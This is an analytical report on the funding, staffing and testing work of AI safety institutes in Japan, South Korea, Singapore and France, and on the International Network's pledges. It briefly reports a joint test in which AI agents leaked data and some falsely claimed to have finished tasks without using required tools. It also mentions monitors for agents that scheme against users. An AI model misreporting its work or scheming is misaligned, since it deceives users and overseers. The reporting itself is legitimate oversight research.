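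The government has not yet made the funding stable. METI passes the supplementary money to the IPA as an operating grant, the kind of payment the LDP requested, but the grant comes from a one-off budget. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the funds to METI on 30 January 2026, ten months into the financial year whose budget supplied them. An institute that learns its budget so late will find it easier to sign contracts with companies than to offer researchers permanent jobs.

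Joint responsibility would give the Cabinet Office, which coordinates Japan's AI policy, a formal role in the institute's work and budget. The institute's July presentation still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as the IPA's supervisors, so the change had not taken effect by then. The LDP supports the change, arguing that the ministry in charge of AI policy should also help pay for the institute. But a third supervisor could slow decisions in an organisation that already complains of too many layers, unless the government simplified the structure at the same time.

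### Fiscal 2027 and the review of the AI law

The budget requests of August 2026 do not show how much the institute will have from April 2027. In the Cabinet Office's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), the largest new AI item is ¥100.9 billion ($672 million) for AI designed for particular industries. It covers safety and risk evaluation of advanced AI, shared data systems, and measures to address problems common to several industries. The Cabinet Office gives no separate figure for the evaluations and does not name the institute in its science and technology requests.

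A smaller item, for the government's AI strategy committee and related studies, would grow from ¥91 million ($610,000) to ¥449 million ($3.0 million). It covers the review of the AI law, preparations for an AI summit in Japan and the organisation of AI policy. METI makes its own budget request, which includes money for the IPA, so the Cabinet Office's figures would not show all of the institute's funding.

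In its staffing request, the Cabinet Office (2026) asked for 155 additional posts for all its work and for an unspecified number of people to promote the use of AI across the economy and government. The institute's employees would not appear in that total because they work for the IPA.

The institute may soon have more to do. In July Takaichi called for a review of the AI law so that the government could evaluate advanced AI, and linked the review to the institute's expansion. On 18 November a government working group presented draft rules for providers of advanced AI that criminals or terrorists could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks. According to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, providers, including foreign ones, would have to take safety measures and report to the government. They would face penalties only if they failed to report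 or disobeyed an order.

If the rules become law, the government will need people who can tell whether a company's report is complete and its safety measures work. The institute is the most likely place to find them, but it will need to hire and keep its own evaluators, because the current contracts for guides and datasets will not provide that expertise.

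## South Korea: an institute inside a public research laboratory

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, or $6.0 million at the rate of 1,480 won to the dollar used in MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The institute had tested 42 AI models by April 2026 but published detailed results for very few.

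### The arrangement with ETRI

The government presented its plan for the institute on 18 October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, and opened it on 27 November. ETRI was to supply the first staff, joined by secondees from other institutions. The office is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. ETRI lists the institute as part of its organisation, alongside its AI computing and telecommunications laboratories. The institute therefore depends on ETRI for posts and pay, and on the ministry for funding.

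Korea AISI's *Organization*, a page on the institute's website, divides the work among three sections, with a fourth for research support:

- AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration studies policy, works with foreign institutes and deals with AI risks to national security.
- AI Safety Framework classifies risks, evaluates models and builds the infrastructure for evaluations.
- AI Safety Research plans and carries out basic research.

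The institute gained a legal basis after it opened. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) explains that the Act provides for the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that studies AI risks and cooperates with others on safety.

The Act also requires safety measures for very powerful systems, defined by a computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The ministry handles enforcement. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described the institute at its opening as "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". The ministry has little leverage, since the maximum fine is 30 million won ($20,000) and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

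### The institute's budget and national AI spending

Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly for the governing Democratic Party, released the figure of 8.9 billion won, which *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reported in September. It covers a single year, unlike Canada's multi-year budget. It may not include all the institute's costs, since ETRI could be paying some salaries and overheads from its own funds. If the institute has about 30 staff, the budget comes to almost 300 million won ($200,000) per person. That would be enough to cover salaries, but it doesn't prove that the budget covers them.

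Kim had announced the increase a year earlier. In October 2025 he said the institute would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand its testing capacity and deepen partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). No figure for the institute's own 2025 budget could be found, so the size of the increase is unknown, as is the split of the 8.9 billion won between testing, research and partnerships.

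The institute's 2027 budget could not be found either, but the ministry's proposal includes a broader figure of 27.4 billion won ($18.5 million) for AI safety and trust, about 36 per cent more than in 2026, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). This covers safety evaluations, red-teaming, measures against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact.

The growth rate implies that the ministry had about 20 billion won for the same purposes in 2026. If the institute's money belongs to this category, the institute received roughly 44 per cent of that amount. The same share in 2027 would give it about 12 billion won ($8.2 million), but the ministry could as easily spend the increase on deepfake research elsewhere.

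| Budget | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | 2025 | Not found |
| Institute | 2026 | 8.9 billion won ($6.0 million) |
| Institute | 2027 | Not found |
| Science ministry, AI safety and trust | 2026 | About 20 billion won ($14 million), calculated from the growth rate |
| Science ministry, AI safety and trust | 2027 | 27.4 billion won ($18.5 million), proposed |
| Science ministry, all AI | 2027 | 9.4 trillion won ($6.4 billion), proposed |
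| Whole government, all AI | 2026 | 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) |

The 9.9 trillion won in the last row pays for a national computing centre, advanced chips, a home-grown AI model and many other projects. The institute's budget equals about 0.09 per cent of that amount.

The two totals in trillions have different scopes. The 9.4 trillion won is the science ministry's share alone, 57 per cent of the government's proposed AI spending according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The whole government would therefore spend about 16.5 trillion won ($11 billion) in 2027, two-thirds more than in 2026. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, still gave the 2027 figure as 9.4 trillion won on 3 December, the day after the National Assembly's plenary session.

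Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, used the ministry's figures to argue that safety was falling behind. The ministry proposes to spend 224 won on models, computing and data in 2027 for every won it spends on safety and trust. In 2024, the first year with any safety money, the ratio was 36 to 1. Much of the change comes from one purchase of processors and servers for 3.85 trillion won ($2.6 billion). Safety testing does not need to grow at the same rate as chip purchases, so the ratio is better evidence of the government's priorities than of how much money the institute needs.

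### Staff since the launch

| Date | Staff | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10 from ETRI, plus secondees | Plan for the opening |
| November 2024 | 8 from ETRI | Staff in place at the opening |
| January 2025 | 18 | Target |
| Later | About 30 | Target without a firm date |
| January 2026 | About 30 | Researchers from the institute at a workshop |
| September 2026 | 7, of whom 6 technical | Evaluation section only |

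The institute opened with slightly fewer ETRI staff than planned but seems to have reached its target of about 30 by January 2026. About 30 of its researchers took part in a four-day meeting it hosted that month with American specialists on AI and weapons of mass destruction, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). That figure may be rounded or include visiting researchers, but no official staff total for 2026 could be found.

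The six technical evaluators therefore make up roughly a fifth of the institute. The seventh member of their section works on law and standards. Lee Jeong-heon's office compared the six evaluators with 34 people in the United States and 31 in Japan. Japan's 31 is its institute's whole headcount, so it is better compared with South Korea's 30 or so, which means the two institutes were about the same size before Japan began its expansion. The comparison with Britain is fairer because both figures count technical staff. South Korea has six evaluators and Britain has more than 100 technical staff, though some of the British staff do research other than testing.

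On the day the institute opened, Asia Business Daily reported criticism that its link with ETRI had left it short of staff for international cooperation and thorough safety work. The newspaper compared the eight ETRI staff with about 130 at the British institute, where salaries reportedly reached 200 million won ($135,000).

Kim's reported remarks that day covered the institute's future work abroad, including discussions of safety standards and planned agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, but did not answer the point about staffing. He had already attended the launch of the International Network in San Francisco. The institute has since continued this international work, but its small evaluation section suggests the critics were right about its testing capacity. In September 2026 Kim called Britain the leader in evaluation technology and told 김 that South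 Korea was strengthening its own capacity to catch up.

More posts may not be enough if too few qualified people apply. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, says South Korea has public training programmes for AI developers, chip engineers and security specialists but none for experts in AI reliability. His company sells such training and would gain from a new programme. Still, an institute that pays public laboratory salaries would struggle to compete for the few people who already have these skills.

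### Tests of 42 models

The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but no detailed results, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). The evaluators run a model themselves to test whether it can help with hacking, gives dangerous biological information or lets a user bypass its safeguards.

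If six evaluators had worked on nothing else for those 16 months, each model would have received a little over two months of one person's time. That is enough for a set of standard tests and some attempts to break the safeguards, but short for a study of whether a model would help a novice carry out a biological attack, which may need outside specialists and human volunteers. The real average was probably lower, because the section also has to build its tests and software. In October 2026, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* described a visit to the institute, where staff demonstrated a platform for evaluating models. By then the institute's tests also covered what AI agents do on their own.

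Computing power is another limit. The institute uses five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office considers this too little to examine models without safeguards or models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Evaluators can test a commercial chatbot over the internet, on the developer's computers, but they have to run a downloaded model on their own servers. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte of memory, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors holds 640 gigabytes. Loading such a model could therefore take two of the institute's five servers.

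Kakao's Kanana is the best-known model the institute has reported on. The institute evaluated it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, and the two described the work as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

The institute's most informative publication is a report of 15 June 2026 on a joint test with Singapore's institute. The test examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. The agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed information inappropriately because they misjudged the situation. Agents that were good at a task did not always handle data safely, and some claimed to have finished work without using the required tools. These findings are useful to a company that wants to connect an agent to its customer files, but the company cannot use them to choose a safer product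 because the report identifies the models only by letter.

Kim promised in June to publish almost everything from future evaluations unless the developer objected, though he said some models might stay anonymous at a company's request. Developers could still use this exception to hide poor results. The institute does not need a developer's help to test models that anyone can download, so it could publish those results with less risk of losing access. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that named the model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

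### Agreements, risk maps and reports

The institute's ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. The work with Google DeepMind concerns safety frameworks and testing methods. The plans with Anthropic include red-teaming AI agents, testing in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats.

Under the OpenAI agreement, the two sides share evaluation methods and benchmarks and exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They had not settled the specific projects or timetable when they signed, according to 김 (2026), in *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대*. The institute also plans to use its own Korean-language test data to look for false answers and unsafe behaviour. This is a sensible niche, since foreign institutes are unlikely to build such data. The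 published terms of the three agreements do not include a right to test models before release.

No published results from the partnership with Scale AI could be found. In October 2025 Kim spoke of deepening the partnership, so some cooperation already existed, but its cost and content are unclear.

At the January workshop the institute presented its "AI Risk Mapping", a method for identifying and classifying new threats to national security. Eleven Americans attended from the State Department, two national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants spent much of the time on biology and saw the combination of AI and biotechnology as a serious danger. A workshop like this is a cheap way for a small institute to learn from weapons specialists it could not employ itself.

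A consortium of 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies started work on the day the institute opened. Kim said that its members would share solutions so that safety rules would not hinder business. Consortium members supplied examples of Korean law and technology for Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), the official Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report. The institute's experts worked on the translation. South Korea has separately pledged $1.8 million a year for research on synthetic content through the International Network.

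The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. Staff extract keywords from three months of news and measure how closely each is connected to the others, and experts then write scenarios from the results, according to Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026). In the fourth issue, from May 2026, "governance" ranked first on all three measures of importance for the first time, according to Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026). The method shows what journalists wrote about, which may differ from what is dangerous. The forecasts need little computing power or access to models, but they don't improve the institute's ability to test new models.

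### The case for independence

Lee Jeong-heon argues that the institute cannot recruit specialists or evaluate models independently as long as it belongs to ETRI. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give it legal independence, with its own budget and control over hiring. Control over hiring would let the institute set evaluators' salaries outside a general laboratory's pay structure, but only if its budget also grew. The institute would also have to take over administrative work that ETRI can now do for it, which would be a burden for an organisation of about 30 people.

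Separating the institute from ETRI would make it only partly independent. The science ministry oversees the institute and also runs a programme to develop competitive Korean AI models. Industry sources told 이 that the institute had probably kept its results private partly because they would show the gap between Korean models and those of the large foreign companies. A separate institute still funded by the same ministry could face the same pressure to withhold results. A legal duty to publish them, with exceptions only for dangerous details and trade secrets, would address that pressure more directly.

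In an interview before the institute's second anniversary, Kim also looked beyond model testing, saying that people who face new worries because of AI must have somewhere to discuss them (김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). If the institute took on this work with its present staff, it would have even less time for evaluations.

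## Singapore and France: institutes formed from existing organisations

Singapore and France set up their institutes by giving existing organisations a new task. Singapore chose a university research centre, and France grouped four public bodies under a common strategy. Both could start with existing staff and equipment, and neither government had to create a separate budget. The main published figure for Singapore, S$50 million, therefore covers a centre with a much wider programme. A French Senate opinion on the 2026 budget mentions the French institute but gives no sum for it.

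### Singapore's S$50 million grant

In May 2024, Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre develops "trust technologies", which help organisations share data safely and check whether digital products are trustworthy. According to the centre, its money comes from a S$50 million grant (about US$37 million at the May 2024 exchange rate) that began on 1 October 2022. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for the digital economy and the media, jointly provide the grant.

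The Edge Singapore reported that the government announced the grant as a five-year investment in digital trust. The grant averages S$10 million (US$7.4 million) a year across four research areas, only one of which explicitly includes AI.

| Research area | Purpose | Connection with AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted analysis | Learning from sensitive data without exposing private details | Mainly privacy |
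| Trusted accreditation | Judging whether digital products are trustworthy | Direct; includes the fairness of AI |
| Trusted compute | Overcoming the limits of secure computing across several systems | Indirect |
| Trusted identity | Verifying digital identities and assets | Indirect |

The centre also has to train 100 researchers, help universities and companies develop products together, and run a "sandbox" where businesses can try out ways of sharing data.

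The grant had been running for almost 20 months when the centre became the AI safety institute. If the centre spent it evenly, it had used about S$17 million (US$13 million) by then and had S$33 million (US$24 million) left for all its work over the next 40 months. The centre's and the institute's descriptions of the grant give no separate figure for AI safety. If a quarter of the grant went to AI safety (a hypothetical share), the institute would receive S$2.5 million (US$1.9 million) a year.

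The institute's cost may also include money from outside the grant. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes IMDA as the overall government agency for the institute. IMDA develops basic policy, represents the institute abroad and works with the centre on technical matters. IMDA may well pay its employees for this work from its general budget, in which case their salaries would come on top of the centre's spending.

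The same division makes the staff hard to count. The institute gives no staff total in its description of itself, and a useful total would have to include people at both the university and IMDA. The figure of 100 researchers is a training target for the whole field of digital trust. It presumably includes the centre's doctoral scholars, some of whom started in 2022, before the centre had its AI safety role.

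If the five years run from the grant's start date, the money will last until the end of September 2027. The institute's website still lists the 2022 grant as the centre's funding, and its text is fairly recent, since it uses the International Network's new name. It is unclear what will replace the grant. *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026) reports a S$1 billion (US$740 million) plan for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, but this is a national programme and not the institute's own funding.

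### Singapore's tests and research

The institute concentrates on testing how models behave in different languages and cultures, and what AI agents do when they work with little supervision. It does much of this testing with foreign institutes and has helped lead the International Network's joint tests.

Its work with Japan's institute dealt with translating local safety benchmarks into other languages. Translating a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can change how hard or how dangerous the questions are. For example, a literal translation of an ethnic insult may mean nothing in the second language, so a harmless answer would no longer show that the model handles the insult safely.

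Singapore worked with Canada's institute to examine whether AI "judges", language models that grade other models' answers, are consistent across languages. Evaluators often use these judges because people cannot read thousands of answers quickly. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 dangerous requests in both English and Malay. If the judge detects all 90 refusals in English but only 80 in Malay, the model will wrongly appear less safe in Malay. An evaluator who does not check the judge might then ask the developer to fix a fault the model does not have.

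The institute has also used Moonshot, its open-source evaluation software, to test agents in several languages. Companies and other governments can use such software without paying for their own. The joint test with South Korea also involved agents, and checked whether they leaked data while carrying out routine tasks.

In a smaller part of its programme, the institute studies users' emotional dependency on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving mental work to a machine. The institute also runs workshops and red-teaming challenges in South-East Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific to teach others how to test models.

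This work is useful to a small multilingual country, and a university centre is well suited to do it. Most of it concerns testing methods and weaknesses in everyday use. The institute's summary of its work does not include tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or a right to examine models before release.

### France's four members

The French institute is INESIA (Institut national de l'évaluation et de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle). Clara Chappaz, then secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, according to the national testing laboratory LNE (2025). Its members keep their own staff, budgets and legal identities.

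| Member | What it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cybersecurity agency, part of the defence and security secretariat | Knowledge of attacks and secure systems |
| Inria | National research institute for computer science | Research, and links with universities |
| LNE | National testing laboratory | More than 15 years of measuring AI systems |
| PEReN | Digital-regulation unit at the economy ministry | Technical help for regulators |

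Two government bodies lead INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, the economy ministry's department for business. They may want different things from INESIA, because a security service has reasons to keep a dangerous finding secret, whereas companies need published tests to improve their products.

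In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the institute's AI programme, said that Inria had worked on these subjects with the other three members for more than a year. It already had bilateral agreements with each. For example, Inria's RegalIA project works with PEReN and studies how large online platforms such as Amazon and Airbnb set prices and rank offers.

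INESIA's mission is to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI, make advanced models more secure and support regulators. This is broader than the mission of an institute that studies only the most advanced models. Le Voyer said INESIA would develop measurements and test procedures for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. National authorities will supervise many of these systems, so INESIA's work could complement that of the EU AI Office, which deals with general-purpose models.

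### INESIA in the French budget

The 2026 finance bill increased funding for the defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), but mainly for purposes other than INESIA. In *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, an opinion for the Senate's law committee, Senator Michel Masset (2025) reported €25 million ($30 million) more for the SGDSN and 18 new posts. He connected the increase with cybersecurity and foreign interference. He mentioned INESIA in one sentence, as a body that brings French research capacities together, and gave no budget or staffing figures for it.

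At most a few of the 18 posts could have gone to INESIA. Three were for Viginum, the unit that detects foreign manipulation of online debate. The SGDSN was also taking on new duties, mainly through ANSSI, under three European cybersecurity laws. The figures come from the government's proposed bill, and the final budget may have differed.

The government's annex to the bill, the *Projet annuel de performances*, describes ANSSI and Viginum in its overview of the prime minister's services but does not mention INESIA. It sets aside about €4.5 million ($5.3 million) for outside bodies that work on national security and cybersecurity, and gives the atomic energy commission and a group that helps victims of cybercrime as examples. INESIA may still have money elsewhere in the annex or in its members' budgets. Only ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, so contributions from the other three members would appear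 elsewhere in the state's accounts.

A small coordinating team would also be easy to miss in the budget. Ten people at an assumed €100,000 ($118,000) each would cost €1 million ($1.2 million) a year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the €431 million ($509 million) the bill allocates to coordinating security and defence, the item that funds the SGDSN.

France's method of counting public employees also hides part-time contributions. The annex measures jobs in full-time equivalents but assigns them to the employer, so an ANSSI engineer who works one day a week for INESIA still counts entirely as ANSSI staff. If, hypothetically, 40 people across the four members each worked one day a week for INESIA, it would have a headcount of 40, equivalent to eight full-time staff, but the budget would show no posts for it.

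The finance bill for 2027, presented on 1 October 2026, does little to clear this up. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article on AI in it and could not clearly identify the €655 million ($773 million) that the prime minister had promised for AI in June. The missing article is weak evidence about INESIA, since a finance bill's spending details are mostly in its tables and annexes. But if €655 million was hard to trace, a much smaller sum for INESIA would probably be hard to find too.

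A new authority called Ariane could add to the confusion. It guides how the French administration uses AI and digital systems, a job it took over from the state's digital directorate, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. Funding for Ariane would therefore not go to INESIA.

### The €13.5 million research programme

The clearest sum connected with INESIA's mission is for research. In September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million ($16 million) programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a digest from the national research centre CNRS. The money comes from France 2030, the state investment plan that also supports INESIA.

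The programme is very probably connected to INESIA, although LaLIST does not link the two. In early 2025 Le Voyer had listed a research programme led by Inria as one of INESIA's missions. He said Inria would run it in its role as an "agency" for national digital research, and Inria launched the new programme in that role.

The sum is about one and a half times the value of the EU AI Office's tender for technical assistance. The digest does not say what period the money covers, so a yearly figure cannot be calculated from it. Nor does it say how Inria will divide the money among its own teams, the other members and universities. A research grant may pay for new tests but not for staff to run them on newly released models.

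Funding for French AI policy has also tended to arrive late. According to the national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), the government planned €1.1 billion ($1.3 billion) for the second phase of the national AI strategy, from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, with six months left, it had used only 35 per cent. The court blamed the slow start of most schemes and found the policy's governance still complex. INESIA's research programme could avoid these delays because the institute's member organisations already exist, but the programme began almost 20 months after the institute's launch.

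### INESIA's first projects

INESIA's first projects were for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Inria contributed through INESIA to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI. It also planned a public leaderboard with the government's AI coordinator, the national computing agency GENCI, LNE and the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard was to rank language models by their test scores, and one of the tests would use questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

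A French leaderboard can help a school or a public office choose a model, because rankings based on English tests may not hold in French. But past exam papers and sample answers are widely available, so models may have trained on them unless the organisers used new questions. The leaderboard measures what a model can do for ordinary users, not whether it is dangerous.

LNE's experience is the strongest evidence that INESIA began with capacity in place. The laboratory has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including robots and software for language and images. It averaged roughly 100 a year over 15 years, far more than the 42 models that South Korea's institute tested in 16 months. But LNE did nearly all of this work before INESIA existed, so the total should not count as INESIA's output. Many of the systems were also probably much simpler than today's large models. It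 is unclear how many evaluations INESIA has published under its own name.

### Advantages and drawbacks of using existing organisations

The main advantage of forming an institute from existing organisations is speed. Singapore's institute began with a centre that had been doing research for over a year and a half. In France, the partners already had agreements in place and needed only a common plan. Canada, by comparison, opened its institute seven months after announcing the funding and took almost seven more to award its first grants. The EU AI Office reached its target of 140 staff about two years late.

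An existing organisation also employs specialists whom a new one may be unable to hire. INESIA can bring together cybersecurity specialists and measurement experts without persuading any of them to change employers. The SGDSN already runs the state's classified computer systems, so handling a secret model should be easier than in Japan, where the institute's members work under different rules and on different computers. Researchers at Inria and LNE would still need permission to use the classified systems.

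The apparent low cost is less convincing, because although a government saves on buildings, managers and recruitment, staff who take on AI evaluations have less time for their previous work. In August 2026, for example, ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products that contain AI and sought an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). An outside check is sensible when methods are new, but the demand for ANSSI's experts means that INESIA has to compete for their time with ANSSI's other work.

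INESIA would be at a disadvantage in such a competition because it has no legal personality. It cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name, so a member or a ministry must do this for it. If ANSSI faces a serious cyberattack, its managers will understandably call their engineers back. An emergency would also affect a separate institute, but its director could at least decide which tests to postpone.

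Funding without a separate budget line is also easy to cut. The 2026 bill removed 25 posts from other services under the prime minister while adding 18 at the SGDSN. A cut to an institute with its own posts would appear in the budget, where members of parliament could object to it, but they might never notice if ANSSI or Inria assigned fewer people to INESIA.

The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, estimated that it needed 15 more posts in 2026 for its work under the AI Act, but the government's bill included none. Masset proposed adding ten. He could make that case because the CNIL has its own budget and a published staff ceiling. INESIA's needs are much harder for parliament to judge, even though the institute is supposed to help regulators apply the same law.

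Responsibility is clearer in Singapore than in France. In Singapore, one centre does most of the research, and IMDA represents the institute abroad and sets basic policy. In France, a weak evaluation could be the fault of the laboratory that ran it, the researchers who designed it or the two departments that set the priorities. Masset's budget opinion covers only the prime minister's side of INESIA, so it could not have fully accounted for the institute's resources even if the SGDSN had published its share.

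The members' other activities can also create conflicts of interest. LNE used its announcement about INESIA to direct companies to its AI Act compliance services. A laboratory that helps write the state's test procedures may gain customers who want to pass those tests. LNE's commercial experience is valuable, and nothing suggests that it has misused its position, but another member should check any procedure from which it could profit. IMDA has a milder conflict because it promotes Singapore's digital economy while overseeing work on AI's dangers.

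On balance, forming an institute from existing organisations is a good way to begin. It suits research on testing methods, which can wait a few weeks when staff are busy elsewhere, but is less suitable for urgent tests of new models. France could reduce the main weaknesses without founding another agency if each member of INESIA published how much money and staff time it contributes, and if the government reserved a few evaluators for the institute. Singapore could do something similar when the Digital Trust Centre's grant runs out, by giving AI safety its own share of the next one.

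## The International Network's joint funding pledges and tests

All six bodies belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose other four members are Australia, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Like France's INESIA, the Network depends on its members' staff and money. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes a forum for research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and does not mention a common budget or a secretariat. The Network keeps costs down by meeting alongside research conferences and AI summits.

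The United States was the network's first chair. In early December 2025, members met in San Diego and confirmed the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which mentions no new money for the role. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI said the coordinator's main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

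The United States has remained a member of the network. It did not take part in the joint test published in July 2025, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending the directors' meeting that month. A year later, Japan AISI (2026) still listed it as one of the ten members.

### The pledges for synthetic-content research

At the Network's launch in November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced "more than $11 million" from governments and philanthropies for research on synthetic content. Researchers were to assess how well existing methods identify such content, develop new methods, and find safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material, such as sexual images of children.

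The total depends on how many years of South Korea's pledge it includes.

| Source | Period | With one year of South Korea's pledge | With all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | US financial year 2025 | $3.80 million | $3.80 million |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | Every year, with no end date; one year counted | $1.42 million | $1.42 million |
| South Korea | Four years | $1.80 million | $7.20 million |
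| Knight Foundation | Not stated | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Not stated | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Omidyar Network | 2025 | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Total | | $11.27 million | $16.67 million |

The Department of Commerce evidently used the smaller total. Even the larger total includes only one year of Australia's funding, A$2.2 million converted at the department's exchange rate. If Australia also paid for four years, the total would be about $21 million.

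Only three of the ten members, the United States, Australia and South Korea, pledged public money. Their pledges total $7.02 million of the $11.27 million. The other $4.25 million comes from two philanthropies and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies jointly finance. The announcement describes separate commitments to support a shared research agenda, with no joint account or application process.

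USAID's $3.8 million, the largest pledge in the smaller total, also had a wider purpose. It was for capacity building, research and the use of safe and responsible AI in the agency's partner countries, "including" research on synthetic content. The announcement gives no figure for that research alone. Without USAID's pledge, the pledges for one year total $7.47 million.

### What became of the pledges

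USAID had little time to spend its share. On 26 February 2025, three months after the announcement, *Nearly 10,000 awards cut from USAID, State Department* (Miolene, 2025) reported the Trump administration's mass cancellation of aid. The cuts affected the agency's work on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reports that cancelling a programme with the Mozilla Foundation to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries put $1.8 million of federal funding at risk.

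By 15 December 2025, USAID (2025) had told its partners that it was finishing its closure. It also stopped advance payments on cancelled awards, so partners had to spend their own money and then claim it back. No evidence has emerged that any of the $3.8 million paid for research on synthetic content. USAID probably never spent most of it on the pledge, though it may have made some payments before the cuts.

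The AI Safety Fund is the only source whose later grants clearly show what happened to its pledge. In late 2024 it invited proposals on "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content". According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the call was for ways to verify AI agents' identity and evaluate their safety. Projects could cost up to $500,000 and last up to a year.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of a total of more than $5 million from this call and two others, on biosecurity and cybersecurity. None of the project titles mentions synthetic content. The recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Toronto, which is studying how groups of AI agents enforce rules on one another. Identity checks could help people tell an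 agent from a human but do little to detect deepfakes.

The fund may still count such work towards its pledge, which covered safeguards against dangerous model outputs in general. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until the institute began to close in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the 11 recipients, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, also belong to the group that will assess biological and other weapons risks for the EU AI Office. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a regulator can easily end up hiring evaluators that the companies it regulates have helped to fund.

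South Korea planned to spend its pledge of $1.8 million a year through its AI safety institute's programme. That annual amount equals 30 per cent of the institute's 2026 budget, but the published budget does not show whether it includes the pledge. If the payments began in 2025, they will end in 2028.

The Department of Commerce wrote that CSIRO "is investing" its money, which suggests that at least some of the research had already begun. It is unclear which projects received the A$2.2 million or the money from the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

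### The pilot test

The joint tests are much better documented publicly than the pledges. Members have published three, all intended mainly to improve testing methods rather than to judge particular models.

| Published | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Mathematics, reading and 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Safety in ten languages; hacking ability |
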